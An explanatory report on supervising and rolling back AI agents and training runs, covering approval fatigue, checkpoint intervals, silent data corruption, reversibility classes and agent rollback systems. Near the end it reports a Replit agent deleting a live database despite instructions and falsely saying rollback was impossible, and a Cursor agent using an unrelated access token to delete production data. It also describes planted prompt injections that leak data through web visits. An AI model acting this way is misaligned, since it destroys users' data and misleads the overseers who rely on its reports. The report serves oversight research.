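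The group with rules did worst, with about 60% of the excessive actions going ahead, compared with 46% under automatic review. Even when participants were asked to approve every action individually, roughly 40% went ahead. Participants in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. The day was simulated, and people may take more care with their own money and files.

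Outside the laboratory, many users stop reading approval requests or switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

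Even a careful supervisor may lack the information needed to notice an error. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a folder and an hour later asks to share that folder with a supplier. The request looks routine to anyone who has forgotten that the list was copied there.

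Sending a reviewer more actions to check can reduce protection, because the reviewer tires. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitor that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues from modelling, not from tests on people, that the second can have the worse outcome. Suppose the first monitor sends the reviewer half of all harmful actions, and the reviewer, still fresh, stops 90% of those. Together they stop 45% of all harmful actions. If the second monitor sends 95% but the tired reviewer stops only 20% of those, they stop 19%.

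Users who manually approve fewer actions are not necessarily supervising less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the whole task. Watching the whole task can catch errors that aren't visible in any single step, but usually after the agent has taken some of the steps.

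### Loosening review in stages

Utah is testing a planned shift from approving an AI system's decisions in advance to reviewing them afterwards. In October 2026 a pilot began in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

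Detection latency increases with each stage. In the first, a physician who recognises a wrong prescription stops it before the patient receives it. In the second, the patient may already be using the treatment, and the latency is as long as the review takes. In the third, a wrong prescription outside the sample may never be detected unless the patient complains.

Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, one in 100 is wrong, and physicians check a random 10%. Each weekly sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including a wrong prescription. On average, it would take five and a half weeks for one to appear in a sample, and by then the system would have written about 11 wrong prescriptions. Becker's gives no sample size for Nolla. The 10% figure comes from Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, which reports it for an earlier Utah pilot where a Doctronic system renews existing prescriptions.

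The early stages are supposed to justify the later ones, but a small number of cases provides limited evidence. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After 500 cases without an error, the limit is 0.6%. Neither result rules out a rare, serious mistake, such as one that affects a single type of patient.

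Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A wrong choice will often cause irritation that clears up when the patient stops the treatment, so a latency of weeks may be tolerable. Doctronic's system renews drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, where a mistake can do more damage. Its physicians therefore review more cases before stepping back, checking the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. (Dinsmore gives the first threshold as 250 renewals for each class of drug.) Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians were still checking each case after five months. They generally agreed with the system, but the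 sample was small and the reviewers were the company's own, so the state has begun an independent review.

### When human supervision works

People can catch errors that nobody designed a monitor to find. Uber's software could not classify the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but anyone watching the road would have seen a person crossing. User complaints can also reveal faults in an online service whose measurements all look normal.

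The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. He was not flying the aircraft or running a checklist, which may have helped him see the pattern. The captain did not record the use of the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew had to work out the problem from the beginning.

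Supervision depends first on whether people have time to respond. Designers should allow for a slow response by a distracted person, which in a car takes 7 to 10 seconds, rather than the average response of 2.7 seconds. If *T* is shorter than the slow response, a machine has to respond first, as Volvo's emergency brake would have done, and people can supervise only what happens over longer periods.

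Reviewers also need to receive few enough alerts to read them all, with enough information to judge each one. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, recommends that tools show an action's consequences and whether the user can reverse it. It also warns against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may result from fatigue. A tool that turns 50 hurried approvals into a permanent "allow" rule would make this mistake.

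Supervisors also need help staying attentive. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and began to monitor operators' attentiveness in real time. A company whose clerks review payments can plant known errors in their work to measure how many they miss. If a clerk catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the miss rate is about 30%, and the company can use that figure in its rule for when its agent should ask. The planted errors should resemble real ones, or the figure will be too low.

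Designers must decide what the system does when no supervisor responds. Uber's software waited one second for the operator, then slowed the car only gradually as it continued towards the pedestrian. An agent waiting for approval of a payment can hold off paying until someone replies.

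## How far back must a system roll, and how many saved states should it keep?

After a supervisor or an alarm catches an error, operators need a good checkpoint to return to. Each checkpoint takes up storage, and saving one takes time because the program usually has to pause while it copies its state.

Engineers have studied these costs most closely for long computations, such as scientific simulations and the training of AI models, which can run on thousands of processors for weeks. Breakdowns are routine at that scale. If each of 100,000 components fails once in 100 years, the whole machine fails about every nine hours.

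### How often to save

Suppose a program takes 5 minutes to save its state, and an error stops it once a day on average. If it saves every hour, the saves take 120 minutes a day. The error destroys the work done since the last save, which is half an hour on average, so the total loss is 150 minutes. If the program saves every four hours, the saves take 30 minutes a day, but the error destroys an average of two hours of work, so the total is again 150 minutes.

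The best interval lies between these two, and J. W. Young published a formula for it in 1974. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Let *C* be the time a save takes, *w* the working time between saves, and *μ* the mean time between errors. The program saves about *μ*/*w* times for each error, and each error destroys *w*/2 of work on average, so the time lost per error is

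$$\frac{\mu}{w}C + \frac{w}{2}.$$

The first term falls as *w* grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −*μC*/*w*² + 1/2, is zero, which gives

$$w = \sqrt{2C\mu}.$$

In the example, this is √(2 × 5 × 1,440) = 120 minutes. The program then spends 60 minutes a day on saving and 60 on repeating lost work. These two amounts are always equal at the best interval. An interval half or twice as long adds only 25% to the total time lost, so operators need only a rough estimate of the error rate.

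Restarting the program also takes time, but that time doesn't depend on *w*, so it doesn't affect the best interval. The formula is an approximation that works when saving and restarting take much less time than *μ*.

More frequent errors call for more frequent saves. Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours when it trained large models on 16,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). If each save held up training for 30 seconds, the formula would give an interval of about 13 minutes between saves.

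### Errors that come to light late

Young's formula assumes that an error stops the program immediately. After some errors, the program keeps running and may save several corrupted states before anyone notices.

Lu, Zheng and Chien extended the theory to such errors in *When is multi-version checkpointing needed?* (2013). They concluded that the best interval is about √(2*C*(*μ* + *m*)), where *m* is the mean detection latency. With a mean latency of four hours, the program in the example would work for 130 minutes between saves instead of 120.

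Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, proved that this correction is wrong and that Young's formula still holds as a first approximation. A late-detected error destroys the work since the last good save and also everything the program does until someone notices. The time lost per error becomes

$$\frac{\mu}{w}C + \frac{w}{2} + m.$$

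The program loses an extra four hours per error however often it saves, so *m* doesn't affect the best *w*. This holds exactly if errors and detection latencies both follow exponential distributions. For other distributions, it holds approximately, and only if *m* is much shorter than *μ*.

Saxena and colleagues reach a different answer for latencies longer than the interval. In their example, an error occurs every hour, a save takes one second and detection takes two minutes. Their best interval is slightly over 2 minutes, whereas Young's formula gives 1.4 minutes. But their formula counts only the whole intervals that fit into the latency, so a latency just short of one interval adds nothing to the calculated loss. An error can begin at any point in an interval, and averaging over those points gives a loss of half an interval plus the full latency, which is the loss Aupy and colleagues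 give.

### How many checkpoints to keep

Late detection has a much larger effect on the number of checkpoints a system needs. Let *I* be the full interval from one checkpoint to the next, which is 125 minutes in the example (120 of work and 5 of saving). If operators keep the latest *k* checkpoints, the oldest is always at least (*k* − 1)*I* old. All *k* can be corrupt only if the error began before the oldest one, so its detection latency must have been longer than that. For exponentially distributed latencies, Aupy and colleagues' bound is

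$$P(\text{all } k \text{ corrupt}) \le e^{-(k-1)I/m}.$$

With a mean latency of 240 minutes, the bound gives these figures.

| Checkpoints kept | Minimum age of the oldest | Chance that all are corrupt, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 hours | 59% |
| 6 | 10 hours | 7% |
| 10 | 19 hours | 0.9% |
| 15 | 29 hours | 0.07% |

The bound assumes the worst timing, in which someone notices the error just after a save. Averaged over all timings, the chance for two checkpoints is 46%.

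These are chances per error, and a long computation has many errors. With one error a day for 30 days, ten checkpoints leave a chance of up to 24% that at least one error will corrupt every checkpoint and force the program to start from the beginning. Fifteen checkpoints reduce this chance to about 2%.

Saving faster can make a full restart more likely. Aupy and colleagues consider a ten-day job with an error about every nine hours, a mean detection latency of about 18 minutes and room for three checkpoints. If saving takes 10 minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is about 100 minutes, and the chance of having to restart the whole job is 1 in 2,617. If saving and restarting take only 1 minute, the best interval falls below 35 minutes and the chance rises to about 1 in 2, because the three checkpoints reach back about an hour instead of more than three hours.

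The operators could keep about seven checkpoints to cover the same period as before. If they have room for only three, they can save less often than Young's formula recommends. Saving every 111 minutes reduces the risk to 1 in 10,000 but raises the share of time wasted from just under 10% to 15%.

Operators can also space the checkpoints unevenly. Six checkpoints at intervals of 125 minutes reach back about 10 hours. If each were instead about twice as old as the next newer one, six could reach back as far as 33 hours. The drawback is a longer rollback for older errors. If an error began 20 hours ago, the program would have to return to the 33-hour-old checkpoint and lose 13 hours of good work.

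*Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (Akturk and Karpuzcu, 2017) points out that two checkpoints are enough if detection never takes longer than one checkpoint interval. One is too few, because an error may occur just before a save and be detected just after it. The save itself can also fail. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes a checkpoint at step 3,009 that was unreadable because of an error during saving, so the developers resumed from step 2,909.

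### Checking a state before saving it

Keeping many checkpoints helps only if operators can tell which ones are good. Aupy and colleagues note that it is often unclear when a late-detected error began, so operators need some way to test a saved state.

If they have such a test, the program can run it just before each save. Every checkpoint is then good, and no error can outlast the latest one. The cost is the time *V* that each test takes, whether or not there is an error. An error also destroys the whole interval's work instead of half of it, because the program continues until the next test. The time lost per error is about

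$$\frac{\mu}{w}(C+V) + w,$$

which is smallest at *w* = √((*C* + *V*)*μ*).

If the test in the example takes 5 minutes, the best interval is again 120 minutes of work, and the program loses 240 minutes per error. Without tests and with a mean detection latency of four hours, it loses 360 minutes. Testing therefore saves time and removes the risk of having no good checkpoint. With a 20-minute test, the program would lose about 380 minutes, slightly more than without tests, but it would still avoid that risk.

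The program can test more or less often than it saves. If tests are quick, it can run several between saves and catch errors sooner. If they are slow, it can save several untested states between tests. After finding an error, it then tests the saved states from newest to oldest until it reaches a good one. When a save took 6 seconds and a test took 100, Aupy and colleagues found it best to test once every three saves.

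This assumes a perfect test. If the test misses some errors, corrupted states can still be saved, and operators again need older copies. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) describes a system that can keep either several unverified checkpoints or a single safe one.

### Rolling back several machines together

When several machines exchange messages, rolling back one can leave the others in states inconsistent with it. Suppose a company's billing machine saves its state at 8:00, 10:00 and 12:00, and its stock machine saves at 9:00 and 11:00. At 12:30 the billing machine detects an error that began ten minutes earlier and returns to its 12:00 state.

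When the billing machine returns to its 12:00 state, it loses its record of an order it sent at 12:15, but the stock machine still holds that order. To remove it, the stock machine returns to 11:00. But the stock machine had sent a report at 11:30, and the billing machine's 12:00 state includes it, so the billing machine has to go back to 10:00. An order from 10:30 then forces the stock machine back to 9:00, and so on until both reach the start of the day. Computer scientists call this the domino effect. Both machines saved every two hours and detected the error within ten minutes, but they lost the whole day's work.

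Coordinated checkpoints prevent this. All the machines pause, finish delivering their messages and save together, so their saved states agree and one rollback is enough. Akturk and Karpuzcu note that coordination generally has more overhead than letting machines save independently, but independent saving makes it harder to find a set of states that are both consistent and free of errors.

Alternatively, each machine can save its state independently and log its messages, then replay the log after a rollback to catch up with the others. Late detection complicates this because a faulty machine may already have sent wrong messages. *Recovery in Multicomputers with Finite Error Detection Latency* (Krishna, Vaidya and Pradhan, 1994) describes a scheme of this kind for latencies up to a known limit. In the paper's simulations, recovery overhead hardly depended on the latency at typical values. None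 of these schemes can recall an email or a payment that has already left the machines.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty processor returns wrong results without any error signal. It is rare on any one chip, but large AI training runs use thousands of GPUs for months. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites reports of a case every week or two during the training of Google's Gemini. It also attributes 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 training run, or about six, to silent data corruption.

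Interruptions reveal only a small part of the problem. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. They found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, equivalent to one incident every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure.

The AEGIS monitor first makes quick checks during training. For example, training programs often compute the same intermediate results twice to save memory, and AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two. It also compares checksums for large matrix multiplications. If a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats part of the computation while the GPU is idle, to distinguish a real error from ordinary rounding. Once it confirms an error, operators can return to an earlier checkpoint. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%. It missed one faulty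 GPU, which other tests later revealed.

Rolling back is not enough if the faulty GPU stays in use. Every incident that AEGIS detected was reproducible on the same GPU. One GPU passed all its tests after a reboot, but the fault reappeared a month later.

Testing GPUs before training doesn't solve the problem either, because many faults develop with age. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Tests before deployment found only a quarter of the confirmed cases, while 40% appeared about a year after deployment.

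Zheng and colleagues also injected faults into training runs to test how quickly different methods detect corruption. A training run adjusts a model in many small steps, and engineers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. Monitoring the loss caught 16% of the faults, after an average of 127 steps. The researchers' own system, SDCHunter, caught 91%, after an average of 3 steps. If a run saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, about half of the errors caught by monitoring the loss would already be in a checkpoint when detected, compared with about 1% of those SDCHunter caught.

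SDCHunter divides the GPUs into two halves, gives both the same data and compares their results, which should be identical to the last bit. It then removes the group of GPUs that differs, and training can resume from the latest verified checkpoint within an hour. Engineers look for the exact faulty GPU afterwards. In production, this replay starts only after a visible failure, such as a crash or a jump in the loss, so the full detection latency can be much longer than 3 steps. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that shows in the loss only once in 10,000 steps corrupts at least ten checkpoints.

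The loss can also be a poor guide to how much damage a fault has done. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into different parts of two small language models during training. Faults in the queries and keys, numbers that determine how strongly each token influences the others, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. Many other faults caused a larger jump that faded. They therefore compute the queries and keys twice and use lighter protection elsewhere, which adds between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time.

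If a monitor catches an error immediately, the rollback can be very short. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found that repeating only the latest training step could effectively limit the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

### Rollback in AI training

Developers also roll back training runs after loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss that can occur even when the hardware works correctly. Google's PaLM model had about 20 spikes during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), PaLM's developers returned each time to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it.

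Skipping the data doesn't always help. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes experiments that skipped the batches with high loss and restored an earlier state of the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model. For one type of spike, this only delayed the next one. The paper concludes that the instability was already present in the model and the optimizer. So even an exact copy of a correctly computed state can be a bad checkpoint to resume from.

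*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of six open language models. The developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and an automatic monitor checked the largest model's recent loss every 30 minutes. If the loss had stayed high for ten steps in a row and had risen far enough, the monitor restarted training from the last checkpoint before the spike.

This usually worked, but in 40 cases the run had to return to an older checkpoint. The deepest of these rollbacks went back 4,217 steps, or about 17 checkpoint intervals. For one of the smaller models, the deepest was 22,124 steps, or 88 intervals. Ten checkpoints at the normal spacing would have reached back at most 2,500 steps. The developers deleted most older checkpoints to save space but kept some permanently, usually one every 5,000 steps.

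In one episode, the loss spiked near step 200,520. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than 40 times and failed each time, succeeding only after a rollback to step 200,000. The developers deliberately set no limit on how often the monitor could retry the same checkpoint, so that an engineer who saw repeated failures at one step would know the checkpoint may be bad and could decide how far to go back.

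In the first phase of the largest model's training, 69% of the spikes occurred in stretches that the developers later discarded by rolling back, so those spikes never affected the finished model.

Even routine recovery takes up a noticeable share of a training run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives productive time as 81.3% of a 69-hour training stage and 86.1% of a 25-hour stage. The 69-hour stage therefore lost about 13 hours to detecting failures, restarting jobs, loading checkpoints and redoing work undone by rollbacks.

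## Which actions of an AI agent can be undone?

A training run can return to a checkpoint because the checkpoint saves nearly everything the run has changed. An AI agent also changes things outside its own checkpoints, such as a customer's inbox, a bank balance or a colleague's file.

### The agent's memory and the outside world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two parts. The first is the text the agent works from, including its instructions, its notes and the results of its earlier steps. Operators can always cut this text back to an earlier point. The second is the state of the outside world, which operators can restore only in part.

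Suppose an agent emails a customer the wrong price at 2:00, and its operators then restore it to a checkpoint from 1:55. The email is no longer in the agent's text, but the customer still has it. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem. Within a group of computers, operators can cancel a message by rolling back both the sender and the receiver, but they can't do this when the receiver is a person.

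A system that can roll back usually holds each outgoing message until it will never need to return to a point before sending it. If crashes are the only errors, the system can save its state and send the message straight away, because a crash is immediately obvious and the saved state is correct. If errors can stay hidden, the saved state may be wrong, so the message has to wait at least as long as detection usually takes. Email programs with an "undo send" button similarly wait a few seconds before sending, so that the user can cancel the message.

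A rollback can also cause a new error. If operators restore an agent to a point before it paid a bill, the text it works from shows the bill as unpaid, and it may pay again. Payment services often prevent duplicates by giving each request an identifier and ignoring any request that repeats one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, points out that an agent tends to write a slightly different request the second time, so the recipient treats it as new. To avoid this, the system has to record irreversible effects and give the restored agent the recorded result instead of repeating the request.

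### Sagas and a travel booking

In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to handle long jobs that a database can't simply cancel. They called such a job a saga. It consists of steps *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, and each step has a compensating step *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. If the job fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

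$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_2, C_1.$$

The job therefore either finishes or ends in a state close to the one it started from.

Suppose an agent has to arrange a guided hike abroad. It reserves a hotel, buys a flight, sends a copy of the traveller's passport to the tour operator for a permit, and then books the hike. The table gives the cost of undoing each of the first three steps, depending on when someone notices a problem.

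| Step | Compensating step | Within a day | After a week | The day before arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve a $500 hotel room | Cancel it | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| Buy a $400 flight | Cancel it | $0 | $150 | $150 |
| Send the passport copy | None | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible |

If the hike turns out to be sold out, the agent can cancel the flight and the hotel without charge, but the tour operator still has the passport copy. The agent could have avoided this by reserving the hike first and sending the passport copy last. In general, an agent should leave irreversible steps until the steps that might fail have succeeded. If the operator won't reserve a place without the passport copy, that order isn't possible, and the agent should ask the traveller before sending it.

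Suppose an agent books a whole trip for the wrong month. Cancelling is free on the first day but costs $150 after a week and $650 the day before arrival. An action's reversibility therefore depends partly on detection latency, the time it takes to notice the error.

A compensating step in a saga can itself fail, for instance because the airline's website is down, and the system then has to keep trying while the deadline approaches. Other people can also act on the intermediate state. The hotel may have turned away another guest while the agent held the room, and cancelling doesn't bring that guest back.

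Zhai and colleagues applied the same idea to users who change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and irreversible ones. Once an agent has taken an action that conflicts with the new instructions, better planning can't remove the need to compensate for it. Developers can reduce how much compensation is needed only by giving the agent tools with better ways to cancel, or by postponing the irreversible steps.

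When an agent receives new instructions partway through a task, one system finds the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them, returns to the point just before it and continues from there. In simulated tasks such as planning an event, the results scored 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 when the agent undid everything and started again, a difference within the range of chance. An agent that ignored the new instructions scored 1.99. The system discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, while a full restart discarded 11.4.

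### Five classes of reversibility

An agent needs to know how reversible an action is before taking it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of reversibility that software can look up at that point. They classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
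|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 (62%) |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 (6%) |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 (3%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7%) |
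| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without approval | 115 (21%) |

Of the 203 tools that can change something, 115 (57%) are classed as irreversible. The share of agents' changes that are irreversible may differ, because the figure doesn't account for how often agents use each tool, and each tool's basic label reflects the broadest effect it can have. The software also has rules that lower the class for particular harmless uses.

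The sources disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi treat intentional delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the leak of a medical record, so the right class depends on the content of the message as well as the tool.

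Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the software around the tool. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a plain text box on a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. The draft came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a box that allowed formatting was lost in all three browsers.

Sufi reviewed a sample of the registry's labels and rated 148 tools. Of these ratings, 75 (51%) matched the registry, 67 were higher (harder to undo) and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable in the registry, but Sufi used that class only twice. Sufi approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them, so the 51% doesn't measure accuracy or independent agreement. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it, which suggests that people can't apply the classes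 consistently until someone spells out those assumptions.

Tool makers' labels are a doubtful substitute for the registry's classes. The protocol lets makers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example, but has no label for actions that an agent can compensate for. Of the 481 tools with comparable labels, 118 would have been classed differently from the registry. In 20 cases, the makers' labels would have let an agent act without the approval that the registry required.

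### What the classes would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recordings of 2,158 agent runs to see which actions their software would have held for approval. In 949 of the runs, the testers had planted malicious instructions in material that the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

Their software would have held that action in all 29 runs. A simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have held it in 18. The other 11 runs involved visits to web pages, which look like reading but can carry private data out of the system in the address the agent requests. Once an agent has read any data, the software therefore treats a web visit as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. Without this web-visit rule, the software would also have held the action in only 18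 runs, so its advantage came entirely from that rule, not from having five classes instead of two.

Both approaches request approval often. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have made 1,904 requests, about 1.6 per run, and the simpler rule would have triggered 1,895. The agent completed its task in 770 of these runs, but only 119 of those would have finished without a request.

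A reviewer may approve an action that should be stopped. In Yan's experiment with a simulated working day, people allowed roughly 40% of the excessive actions even when they had to approve each action. At that rate, a reviewer would stop about 17 of the 29 attacks.

### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

Restoring even an exact copy of the earlier state may be wrong, because it also erases later work. Suppose an agent introduces an error into the second paragraph of a shared report at 9:00, a colleague rewrites the fifth paragraph at 11:00, and someone notices the error at noon. Restoring the 8:59 copy removes both the error and the colleague's rewrite.

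Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to restore a file after an agent's edit, using four versions of a text file in each situation.

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
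| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. It was the only method that removed the error and kept the later work, but it couldn't separate two edits to the same line.

Trying to undo an agent's action in a database or version control system could remove work that someone else had done later. When an agent created a database table and someone later added a row, deleting the table also deleted the row. This returned the database exactly to its original state, so a test that checked only for that would have passed despite the lost row. In Git, a system that programmers use to track changes, a command to undo the latest change removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the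 agent's in place.

In all these tests, the damage came from work done between the error and the rollback. The longer an error in a shared file goes unnoticed, the more likely some of this work is to overlap with it, so that a merge can't separate them.

### Systems that roll back an agent

Several research groups have built systems that return an agent to an earlier step when its attempt goes wrong. The earliest of the three discussed here is GA-Rollback, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent*, tested on number puzzles, simulated housework and online shopping. It works as follows:

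1. One language model chooses an action and carries it out.
2. A second model examines the action and its result.
3. If the second model finds an error, it names the earliest wrong step and explains the problem. The system ignores this feedback if the second model's token probabilities are too low.
4. The system resets the environment and repeats all the actions before the wrong step.
5. The first model tries again with the explanation in its text.

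Li and colleagues combined the system with Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes down what went wrong and starts a new attempt. This raised the share of tasks completed by 2 to 6 percentage points over Reflexion alone, depending on the model. Step 4 limits where the system can work because it repeats earlier actions. That is harmless in a simulated kitchen, but an agent with a real email account would resend all its earlier emails.

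AgentRewind avoids this by saving both the files and the agent's text at each step. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores the files and text saved at that checkpoint, without repeating any actions, and adds the note. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering assignments. They also tested it with one part removed at a time.

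| What the system does | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62% |
| Restores files and text, keeps notes | 88% |
| Restores files only, keeps notes | 66% |
| Restores files and text, keeps no notes | 51% |
| Restores text only, keeps notes | 44% |

Restoring the agent's text but not the files was worse than not rolling back at all, probably because the text no longer matched the files. Rollback without notes was also worse than no rollback, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

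In one assignment, an agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue some files, including six deliberately damaged test files that it had to leave unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent without rollback made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Agents that started over recovered the originals but lost the finished repairs. AgentRewind returned to the point just before the program ran, which recovered the originals and kept the repairs.

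Detection was unusually easy in these tests because the agent received a message naming the first unmet requirement each time it submitted its work. Real users seldom have such a reliable check. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of command-line tasks, where success rose from 79% to 83%.

After a rollback, notes from the abandoned attempt can help or mislead the agent. If an agent unlocks a door and then rolls back, its note that the door is unlocked is now false, though its note that the key is in the drawer may still be true. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates lasting knowledge from statements about the current state. In its system, Rollback-Induced Reflection, a reviewing model checks the run at varying intervals and when the agent requests a check. If a check leads to a rollback, the system looks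 for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the problem is absent, to keep as much good work as possible.

Yu and colleagues tested their system with three language models on housework, science experiments and general research questions. With each model, the system's average success rate was 3 to 7 points higher than the best alternative's. One model completed 68% of the science tasks with no recovery method, 70% with notes alone, 69% with rollback alone and 77% with both. On two of the three models, GA-Rollback did worse than an agent with no recovery method. An unnecessary rollback discards good work, and GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per science task, compared with about once for the new system.

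These methods can undo little in the outside world. AgentRewind restores the files in one folder and can't undo network requests or changes made in other companies' systems. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offered any form of rollback, the rarest capability they looked for. Most of the works dealt with storing and retrieving information. Some of the 27 only correct an agent's own memory, and the survey describes undoing an external effect, such as a payment, as rarer still.

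### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people build programs by describing them. According to his public posts, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

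The Replit agent wrongly said that its action could not be undone. An operator who believed it might have spent days rebuilding the data by hand. Checking the storage system for copies is safer than relying on the agent's account.

The second case began on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test version of software from PocketOS, whose customers are mostly car-rental businesses. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives founder Jer Crane's account. The agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data.

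The deleted volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were lost too. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

Railway recovered PocketOS's deleted database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, and Crane confirmed the recovery. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Railway had separate "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failures. These later reports mention no lasting loss of the database, though Crane's first posts described the data as gone. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss".

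Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so detection was fast. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Detecting the error sooner would have made almost no difference, but a tested way to restore the volume could have saved more than a day. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion looked irreversible to PocketOS but was only hard to recover, because another company held a copy.

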